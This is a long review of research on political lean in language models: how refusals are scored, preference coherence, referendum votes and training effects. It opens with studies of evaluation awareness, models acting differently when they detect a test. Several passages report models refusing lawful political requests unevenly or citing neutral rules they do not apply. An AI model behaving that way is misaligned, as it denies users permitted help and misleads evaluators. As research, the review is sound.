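*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is less sceptical. Its probe, trained on simple pairs of contrasting prompts, also worked on benchmarks outside its training data, across six open-weight models. But the paper argues that no single metric captures evaluation awareness, because what a probe detects, what a model writes about being tested and how the model then behaves can differ.

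The most direct evidence on political answers comes from an experiment with eight open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers inserted remarks about being tested into this reasoning, or removed them, and measured how the answers changed on political opinions, safety, alignment and moral dilemmas. The changes were generally very small, although some models shifted moderately on some benchmarks.

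Törnberg and Schimmel found something similar when the asker was an academic auditor who told the models that the questions were part of research on language models. Each model's share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within 5 percentage points of its default, and the shifts had no consistent direction. So announcing a test hardly changes political answers. But the models may have already treated the unannounced questionnaire as a test, in which case the announcement added nothing. The experiment with written reasoning has a similar limitation, because deleting a remark about being tested does not remove the multiple-choice question that prompted it.

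## What do refusals and non-answers hide?

Whether a model answers can depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics through small talk and then asked six AI systems a political question. On abortion, Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude took one 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. A tester who discarded the refusals and scored the rest would have learned how Claude talks about abortion with strong conservatives, but very little about how it does so with other people.

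### Four kinds of non-answer

Four kinds of reply complicate the scoring. A refusal declines the request, and a hedge commits to neither side. A model may also give a disclaimer followed by an answer. For example, when asked whether the government should ban assault weapons, it may reply that it has no opinions because it is an AI, and then argue for the ban. Finally, a model may reject the premise of a question, such as by responding to "Why does the government hide the real crime figures?" that the figures are public.

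Testers disagree about which of these count as refusals. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and counted a reply as a refusal only if nothing substantial in it advanced the user's goal. Timoneda also counts answers that take no position. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, did the same in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) when it had demanded a yes or no and the model gave both sides. A balanced answer on gun control, the kind OpenAI wants from its models, could therefore raise a model's refusal rate in one study and lower it in another.

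Refusals also have different sources. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between refusals that the model writes itself and error messages or stock replies, which probably come from a filter outside the model. Such filters can react to text that has little to do with the question. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a Chinese company whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

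Omissions are harder to detect because the reply looks complete. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model's description of a politician left out an achievement or an accusation that most other models mentioned. This method can't find anything that most models leave out.

### Drop them, split them or fail them

A tester can drop refusals, score them as the midpoint between the two sides, or score them as failures. Suppose a model receives 100 requests from the left and 100 matching ones from the right. It refuses 5 from the left and 20 from the right, and a grader gives every answer it does write 0.90 out of 1. If the tester drops the refusals, both sides score 0.90 and there is no gap. If each refusal counts as zero, the averages are

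Left: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Right: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The model's answers are equally good for both sides, but a conservative is four times as likely to get no answer. Counting refusals as zero captures that difference, but also treats every refusal as a mistake. If 15 requests from the right and none from the left had asked for invented quotations, the gap would be due more to the requests than to the model.

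Midpoint scoring suits questionnaires, where each answer falls on one side. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, gives the left's answer to 30 and the right's to 10.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Calculation | Left share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Score them as the midpoint | (30 + 60 × ½) / 100 | 60% |
| Assume all would have gone right | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Assume all would have gone left | (30 + 60) / 100 | 90% |

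The last two rows are bounds on what the model would have chosen if it had answered everything. The gap between them equals the refusal rate, and here it is too wide to tell which way the model leans. With 5 refusals, the gap would be only 5 points.

Midpoint scoring multiplies the lean by the share of questions answered. Among the 40 answers, the model is 25 points left of an even split, and 25 × 0.4 gives the 10 points in the second row. A developer could shrink a model's measured lean just by making it refuse more often.

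A refusal doesn't necessarily express a moderate view. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which people chose a middle option because they held a middling opinion, were undecided, or didn't want to reveal what they thought. Survey researchers sometimes treat reluctance and indecision differently. The plan for *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment with American voters, drops refusals as missing data but gives "don't know" the median value on most scales. It is hard to know whether a model's non-answer is more like reluctance or indecision.

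Dropping refusals can remove the most informative part of a test. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with European survey respondents and left out any question that at least one model refused completely, including the one about where respondents place themselves between left and right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of its policy questionnaire, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6 percent. Its averages for that questionnaire therefore cover only models that answered most of it.

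To see how much refusals affect a result, researchers can fill in the missing answers and repeat the analysis. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, fills in the most common answer to each item. This check is useful but weak, because it assumes that the refused answers would have resembled the others. Calculating bounds, the lowest and highest results that the missing answers could produce, avoids that assumption.

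### A gap that seven tools missed

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether common tools for scoring bias would detect uneven refusals. They asked three models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a particular mental health history. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered every time. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. When asked what to do, such as whether to help someone with housing, Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76.

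Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring. Kashif and colleagues instead ran all 154 refusals through seven tools: two word lists, a toxic-language classifier and four language models acting as judges. None of the tools detected the disparity.

- One word list found almost nothing objectionable in the refusals, so adding them made the models look less biased against North Koreans.
- The other list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the gap. It did so only because the list contains the entry "can" and the software had split "can't" into two pieces. Without that entry, the effect vanished.
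- The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals at all.
- Two judges flagged most replies of any kind, and the other two rated nearly all refusals as unbiased. On the questions about feelings, the Llama judge had flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03.

A more capable judge would have the same problem if it were given one reply at a time. Suppose a landlord sends the same polite rejection letter to 43 of 60 applicants from one group and 20 of 60 from another. Nobody could find the discrimination by reading one letter, because the discrimination is the difference between the two rates. The Llama judge flagged a refusal as unequal service in 10 of the 154 cases, but it had no information about which group Llama refused more often, and it flagged refusals about Americans in the same way. Combining several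 such tools doesn't help, since none of them compares refusal rates between groups.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its answer scores, and counting disclaimers separately from refusals. In their own data, combining the two would have almost hidden a gap between groups. On the questions about feelings, the three models opened 28 answers about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI, but only 8 about North Koreans. Disclaimers and refusals together came to 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans.

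An early version of the refusal filter missed 20 of Llama's replies because they had a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one. With that version, the ratio on the questions about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and only Llama refused. The subject was nationality, not party politics, and sanctions on North Korea may explain its refusals. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are, or whether current assistants refuse conservatives more often than liberals. The point about scoring replies one at a time applies to any model and any subject.

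Some older results show refusals varying with a persona's politics. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* found that three models refused requests with a right-wing persona much more often than those with a left-wing one, though the requests were for disinformation and refusing was right in both cases. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, GPT-4 refused 23 percent of attitude questions when it had to answer as the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg and 98 percent as the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. The stated reason was that it couldn't speak as Haider "or any other real person", which would also rule out Luxemburg.

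### When only one version gets an answer

A grader that sees a model's replies to both versions of a prompt can at least notice when the model refused only one. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used this approach for international conflicts in *Poli-Bias*. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. The paired scenario swaps the two countries and keeps every other detail the same. Seven open-weight models had to classify such acts under international law, rate their severity, or defend one of the countries. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the inconsistency between the two replies from 0 to 15.

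The table shows results for four of the models on 600 pairs about countries in conflict or political tension. The last two columns leave out pairs with any refusal or rejected premise.

| Model | Refused only one version | Rejected the premise of only one | Inconsistency, all pairs | Without refusals | Without rejected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 18.0% | 22.3% | 4.96 | 3.56 | 3.27 |
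| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.2% | 14.2% | 4.16 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.8% | 1.0% | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.83 |

Much of the inconsistency in Alibaba's two Qwen models came from answering one version and not the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of all seven models, which Abboud and colleagues attribute partly to how often it refused both versions, since that counts as consistent. But these refusals can't explain much, because excluding them raised its score only from 2.87 to 2.98, about level with Gemma, which hardly ever refused.

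Rejected premises are harder to judge because the model may be right to reject them. A model that has learned which country invaded the other may treat the reversed scenario as an error and correct it. Abboud and colleagues call this the accuracy channel. Two experiments support it. When they told the models to accept the stated facts, both Qwen models became more consistent. When they moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the training data, Qwen3.5-122B's one-sided rejections rose from 22.3 to 27.8 percent.

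So some of the unequal treatment probably came from factual knowledge rather than sympathy for one country. But accuracy doesn't fully justify it. Of the 260 one-sided rejections, 56 disputed a country's status rather than the facts, and whether Taiwan or Kosovo is a country is a political question. The Qwen models were also especially inconsistent on scenarios involving China. Whatever the cause, a one-sided rejection gave one user a correction instead of the legal analysis the other received.

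### Refusals by developer and language

Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, while the five American models refused at most 3 percent. Models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country mattered much more than the language. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

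A count of refusals would have missed some non-answers, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship or an ordinary mistake. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more tightly controlled test on newer models. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government between requests. The table shows how often the models refused outright in English.

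| Developers | Request about China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi provided a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. The American models also refused more often when the place was in China, so the sensitivity isn't unique to Chinese developers.

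Broader comparisons between developers are much less clear. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful ones. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but shuffling the country labels at random would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Martorell and colleagues tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests about power. The odds of refusal were 2.3 times as high for the Chinese models, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Those requests named no real places, and a developer's origin may matter mainly on subjects that its own government considers sensitive.

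Language can change the form of a non-answer as well as its frequency. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were far less sensitive to the subject in Chinese. Counting deflections as non-answers widened the gap in Chinese, though it remained smaller than in English.

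Averages can also hide differences between languages. Martorell and colleagues compared refusals in eight languages, leaving out two models whose Swahili answers were unusable. Averaged over the other 22 models, refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 percentage points of each other for every type of request. Individual models had larger gaps than chance would produce, but the languages with more refusals varied by model, so the gaps mostly cancelled out in the average. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports almost equal refusal rates for DeepSeek, 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. But DeepSeek more often refused questions about free speech and liberalism in China when the language was English, and questions about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when it was Chinese.

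Models from outside China also show large gaps in refusals between languages. Timoneda cites an earlier finding that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili.

The Oversight Board compared countries instead of languages. In March 2026 it asked ten models, in English, for protest flyers and limericks against leaders and governments. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about five places where people may freely criticise the authorities, such as Chile and Japan, and 34 percent of those about five that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Some replies stated an even-handed rule that the model didn't follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers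 against Turkey's president, in one case citing a policy that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but wrote all five requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

When the Board asked for opinions, models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they more often recommended supporting the governments that allow criticism. The Board excluded refusals from this comparison and acknowledges that models that rarely refuse, such as Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, had a disproportionate influence on it. The comparison is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.1, which usually declined to answer.

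### Is refusing everyone neutral?

There is a good case that refusing to answer is neutral. Patten describes several ways a state can treat groups equally, and the simplest is to stay out of their disputes. Gemma did this on abortion by giving every user the same non-answer, so no user could complain that someone with other views got more help. A company might also reasonably think that a system with hundreds of millions of users should not tell them what to think about abortion. Timoneda's results suggest that the systems hold back because of policy, not because they are unable to take sides, since all six sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

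The main objection is that equal refusals can have unequal effects. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 66 percent of requests to mobilise them against it. Even if both rates had been 60 percent, the refusals could have hurt critics more, because a government has officials and broadcasters to organise its rallies, while its critics may have only a few volunteers and a chatbot. This is again Iwasa's problem of Uruguay and the two armies. The Oversight Board adds that international human rights law protects political criticism, and that a refusal built into a model can carry over to every product that uses the model.

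A defender of these refusals could argue that nobody needs an AI to write a flyer, and that declining to help is different from censoring. This argument is fairly persuasive for flyers but weaker when people use the assistant to find out what happened, since they may not know what they are missing.

Refusing "everything political" also requires someone to decide what is political. If a developer classified abortion as contested but gun control as a matter of public health, its model would refuse to argue either side on abortion but might argue for one side on guns. The list of refused topics could then favour a party even though each refusal was even-handed.

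Refusing both sides equally keeps a promise to treat them alike, but it falls short of what OpenAI and Anthropic promise. OpenAI lists refusing to discuss controversial topics as a form of steering, and Anthropic promises equal engagement as well as equal quality. Equal refusal also isn't evidence that the model has no preference. If a model refuses all 100 questions in a test, it might have chosen the left's answer on none of them, all of them, or any number in between.

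## When is a lean a preference of the model?

A refusal can hide a preference, but an answer can also suggest one that isn't there. If a model must choose between a carbon tax and a cut in petrol duty, it has to name one. It might name the same one every time without this choice having any bearing on the essays and advice it writes for users. Four criteria help to separate a preference of the model from an artefact of the test:

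- Coherence: the choices fit together, so a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C.
- Stability: the lean survives changes of wording and setting.
- Prediction: a lean measured in one task helps an observer predict what the model does in another.
- Origin: researchers can trace the lean to something in the model's training.

No single criterion is enough. A model that always picked the alphabetically first option would make perfectly coherent choices, but they would have nothing to do with politics. A lean can be a preference without a known origin, since people have many preferences that nobody can explain. But if the lean has a known cause in training, the test is less likely to have produced it, and the developer knows what to change.

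### Fitting one scale to many choices

Economists describe coherent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit such a function. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones.

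The researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². In this model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the fitted means are 0.8 for a carbon tax, 0 for school vouchers and −0.5 for a border wall, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the tax over the vouchers 79 percent of the time and over the wall 90 percent of the time. If the researchers never asked it to compare the tax with the wall, the second figure is a prediction that they can check.

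The function fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would form cycles in 25 percent of triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and 92 percent when the outcomes were political policies. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new sets of outcomes and also found that more capable models chose more coherently.

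Mazeika and colleagues fitted AI models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. As reference points, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer in the roles of more than 30 politicians and party averages. They used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which a set of answers varies most. The main dimension clearly separated left from right, and most of the AI models were close together. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports of a left lean.

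The experiment gives stronger evidence that the models' political choices were coherent than of where the models stood relative to politicians. One ranking accounted for most of the choices, so they were not a series of unrelated answers. But the politicians' views came from one model's impressions of them, and if that model exaggerated Republicans' views, every other model would look further from Republicans than it was.

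### When "no preference" is an option

The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* is Mazeika and colleagues' calculation, from GPT-4o's forced choices, that the model would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this result depended on the answer format. GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country, and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale again produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison.

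Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy was largely a product of the format, but a finding by Mazeika and colleagues complicates this. When models had no clear preference, they tended to pick the same letter whatever it stood for. GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Swapping the options cancels this effect and leaves a 50–50 split. If GPT-4o had been strictly indifferent between countries, its forced choices should have cancelled out in the same way, but they didn't.

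"No preference" is also the answer any developer would want, so GPT-4o may have learned it as a stock reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny valuing nationalities differently if asked directly. Both results could therefore be right, because GPT-4o may have a consistent way of breaking ties that appears only when it has to choose.

For a user, the better format is the one that resembles the task. An assistant that ranks grant applications has to put one first, but one that explains immigration policy can nearly always decline to pick a side. Khan and colleagues asked about lives rather than policies, so their result doesn't show that the political ranking would also disappear. It could well weaken, since many models gave neutral answers about general values when Mahajan and colleagues allowed them to.

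### A harder test of coherence

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each outcome and its six versions formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after checks. A ladder about freedom of speech, for example, might run from a total ban on criticising the government to full legal protection for critics. If a model prefers the middle step to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every higher step to that outcome.

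The researchers compared each step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, in 16 model configurations. On average, only 59.5 percent of the resulting curves kept their order, meaning the model never chose a better step less often than a worse one. The models did recognise the order, since they picked the better step 97 percent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly. Coherence was lowest on personal freedom and religion, at about 40 percent for both, which is a bad sign for political tests because many political disputes concern these topics.

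Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 54 percent. Reasoning before answering raised those scores to 59 and 74 percent.

This measure can be too strict or too lenient. One small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, even though a curve without dips closely fitted the average result. But a perfectly flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the steps would score 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80 percent, and its average curves were notably flat. Together with the earlier results, the ladders suggest that models have a strong general order of preference but are quite inconsistent among close alternatives.

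### Rewording and changes of setting

Small changes in wording barely change the overall ranking. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Sakhawat and colleagues found that phrasing explained very little of the variation in questionnaire scores.

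Answers to individual questions are less stable. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. The average shift was often larger than the typical variation (one standard deviation) among 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions. These shifts are compatible with a stable ranking, because a model may always put a cure for a disease above a kayak and still move from "agree" to "strongly agree" when the order of the answers is reversed.

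In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The 50 outcomes ranged from gaining a dollar to nuclear war. Rankings in different settings correlated at 0.96 on average, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The high correlation comes mainly from easy comparisons. A change of setting will hardly ever put nuclear war above gaining a dollar, but it can easily reverse two outcomes that were already close.

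The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable than the ranking. For a typical pair, the ratio of the two utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings. A claim such as "the model values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones" therefore needs to name the setting as well as the model.

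In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on matters such as culture and democracy. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the results significantly in 10 percent of comparisons between prompts, and changing the task changed them in 37 percent, so a tester who only paraphrases leaves out the change with the larger effect. Political answers are also sensitive to the setting, though these experiments did not compare political policies. Such answers shift with the language, as *Clash of Languages* found, and most models' partisan answers reversed when the asker said they were conservative.

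Such shifts don't rule out a preference. A person may tell coarser jokes in a bar than at work and still have a settled taste in jokes. But if a model's political answers depend this much on the asker and the task, any preference we attribute to it has to include those conditions. It is more accurate to say that the model favours the left's answer when nobody has mentioned their politics than to say that it is left-wing.

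### From a questionnaire to the ballot

Joel Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares answers on policy questions with votes on real laws. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet with a summary, background and the arguments on both sides. Barmettler first gave models a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. He compared 66 models' answers to 67 questions with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. All 66 models fell in a narrow band to the left of the parliament's centre.

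Barmettler had nine leading models vote on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the ballots in the main version of the test, which left eight models. He compared their votes with the official recommendations of six parties. For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with them. A negative correlation means that the model tended to agree more with parties further to the left.

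| Eight leading models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Average agreement, Social Democrats against the Centre party | Social Democrats 4 points higher | Centre 22 points higher |

On the referendums, most models agreed most with the Centre or the centre-right Liberals. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals in both tests. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible for this test with eight models, so all eight must have moved in the same direction. The lack of a significant correlation on the referendums is weaker evidence, because a correlation across six parties has to be very strong to be significant, and a model that favoured the centre over both ends equally would have a correlation of about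 zero.

A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether its votes were closer to the left or the right (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). With eight models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The models' Smartvote positions also varied little, which makes any link harder to detect. The result doesn't support the idea that a questionnaire predicts votes, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong link.

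Two models voted No on most of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 rejected 45 (94 percent) and Mistral Large rejected 40 (83 percent). Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals a progressive would support and 94 percent of those a conservative would support. For Mistral, the figures were 78 and 88 percent. Barmettler calls this aversion to change. It can look like a move to the right in his main measure, because the left's recommendations more often favour change. A model that rejected everything would agree with each party as often as that party recommended a No. But aversion to change can't explain the whole result, since the other six models also moved, and their share of Yes votes didn't differ significantly from half.

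### How much the referendums show

The main version of the referendum test gave models only the short summary, without the arguments, whereas the Smartvote questions came with arguments for and against. Leaving out the arguments had a limited effect on the votes. When Barmettler supplied more of the booklet, models kept the same vote 81 to 96 percent of the time. The main exception was Grok, whose share of Yes votes rose from 6 to 25 percent with the full text.

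The change of answer scale is a larger problem. Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no", which earn partial agreement with a party, but a ballot allows only Yes or No. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Liberals by 6, and the change of scale may explain part of each drop. Barmettler argues that converting four answers into two lowers agreement in general but can't reverse its direction, so the change of direction is more trustworthy than the sizes of the drops.

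The two tests also asked about different issues, so a model could have the same views throughout and still agree with different parties on each. The contrast between principles and policies is also less sharp than the title suggests, since one Smartvote question asks about something quite concrete, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. A better comparison would give a model the same proposal once as a questionnaire item and once as a ballot.

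Memory is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 referendums, most or all of which newspapers had covered before its release. Barmettler argues that remembering the results wouldn't explain why models agreed with centrist parties, but it could if those parties were usually on the winning side. A model can't have memorized the results of votes held after its release, and alignment with the public didn't fall significantly on those votes. But no model with a known release date seems to have had more than a handful of them. Llama matched the public on 75 percent of earlier votes and 62.5 percent of the eight later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

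Language also affected some models' votes more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages on 98 percent of proposals, and Mistral did so on 50 percent. Mistral voted Yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh ballots. Its aversion to change was therefore not stable across languages, while Grok voted No in every language on more than 80 percent of the ballots it answered.

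The experiment is convincing evidence that models with left-wing questionnaire scores don't necessarily vote left-wing. It is much weaker evidence that the models are centrists, because the vote was still a one-word forced choice, and users who ask about a referendum usually want an explanation.

### Decisions in role-play

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) let models explain themselves in 20 scenarios about matters such as a minimum wage, police cameras and gender in school sport. In each scenario, a model played a person involved in the dispute. It described its thoughts, weighed conflicting loyalties, named what it would not give up as a deadline approached, and then justified what it had sacrificed. Three judge models rated the replies on ten traits, five classed as liberal and five as conservative, and the ratings produced a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

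Seven of the eight models scored between about +25 and +39. Their positions hardly changed as the pressure grew, with an average shift of 0.6 points from the first stage to the last. Grok 4.1 was the furthest right, but the paper gives its average as −7.8 in one place and −17.8 in another. The −7.8 figure was not significantly different from zero.

The zero point is doubtful because the judges gave a deliberately balanced reply an average score of +15.5. One likely reason is that the scoring counts "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative, so careful writing scores as more liberal whatever it recommends. If the balanced reply were the zero point, the seven models would be about 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok at least 23 points to the right.

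The decisions were less uniformly left-wing than the scores. Only GPT-5.4 mini plainly supported a $25 minimum wage, while Grok, Claude and one version of Qwen opposed it. None of the eight models supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools, and all supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk. As in the Swiss result, the models' language sounded more progressive than some of their choices. But Khetan and Khetan can't tell whether the choices belonged to the model or to the character it was playing. The scores also became more sensitive to paraphrasing in the later stages.

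### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People usually put in more effort for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do too. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese, for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low in its earlier choices. Three judge models then compared the two entries without seeing which outcome each was written for.

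The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because when they were explicitly told to try hard, they produced the winning entry 77 percent of the time. They also took the sponsor into account, since an entry whose prize would fund something plainly harmful won only about 40 percent of the time against one with no such prize.

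Three of the four groups of outcomes were about saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually a good cause. That may have left little reason to work less hard for it. Still, the experiment separates two easily confused meanings of "preference". The models consistently chose some outcomes over others, but showed no sign of trying to bring about the ones they chose.

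For political neutrality, it matters more whether such choices predict advice, and the evidence on this more strongly supports the idea of a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

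*AI Revealed Preferences* objects to much of this research because a "revealed" choice is often only hypothetical. A model that saves a painting in a story has no reason to think a painting is at stake. The objection applies equally to the Swiss ballots and the role-play. It is weaker for real user requests, because an essay on gun control is the same product whether a tester or a student requested it.

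### Tracing a lean to training

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues examined where the lean comes from by comparing models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They based a questionnaire on political science theory, varied the prompts, and classified the stance of 88,110 answers from 11 models. The instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left. But the scores were often unstable, and the Political Compass test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

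This fits the older finding that OpenAI's davinci was closest to moderates while its successor with human-feedback training was closest to liberals. However, base models may score near the centre only because their answers are incoherent, as Rozado suspected. In the ladder test, the base version of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, kept only 10 percent of its curves in order, compared with 80 percent for the tuned version without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base version by its internal probabilities, which rarely produce exact ties, so part of that gap may come from the method. Later training may have given the models a political position, or made them consistent enough for a questionnaire to detect one they already had.

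*PoliticsBench* may have compared two assistant versions of Qwen, in which case it can't show what assistant training did. Khetan and Khetan describe the first version as a base model, but the name they give for it appears to be that of a model Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. If it was a base model, the similar scores of 25.7 and 26.1 would be contrary evidence, suggesting that the training had little effect on the lean.

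Researchers also disagree about why different companies' models end up in similar positions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the text that models first learn from, because it overlaps heavily between companies. Barmettler thinks later training is the more likely cause, and points out that Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German. But Chinese and Western developers may have used much the same German text, so the similar answers don't settle the question.

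Changing the training of one model is a cleaner test. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. To create the assembly, they took profiles from American census data, assigned each to one of the two main parties with equal probability, and had a larger Llama model answer 12,746 questions as these citizens. They trained the small model on 80 percent of the results. On the remaining questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 percent. Its political lean also visibly shrank.

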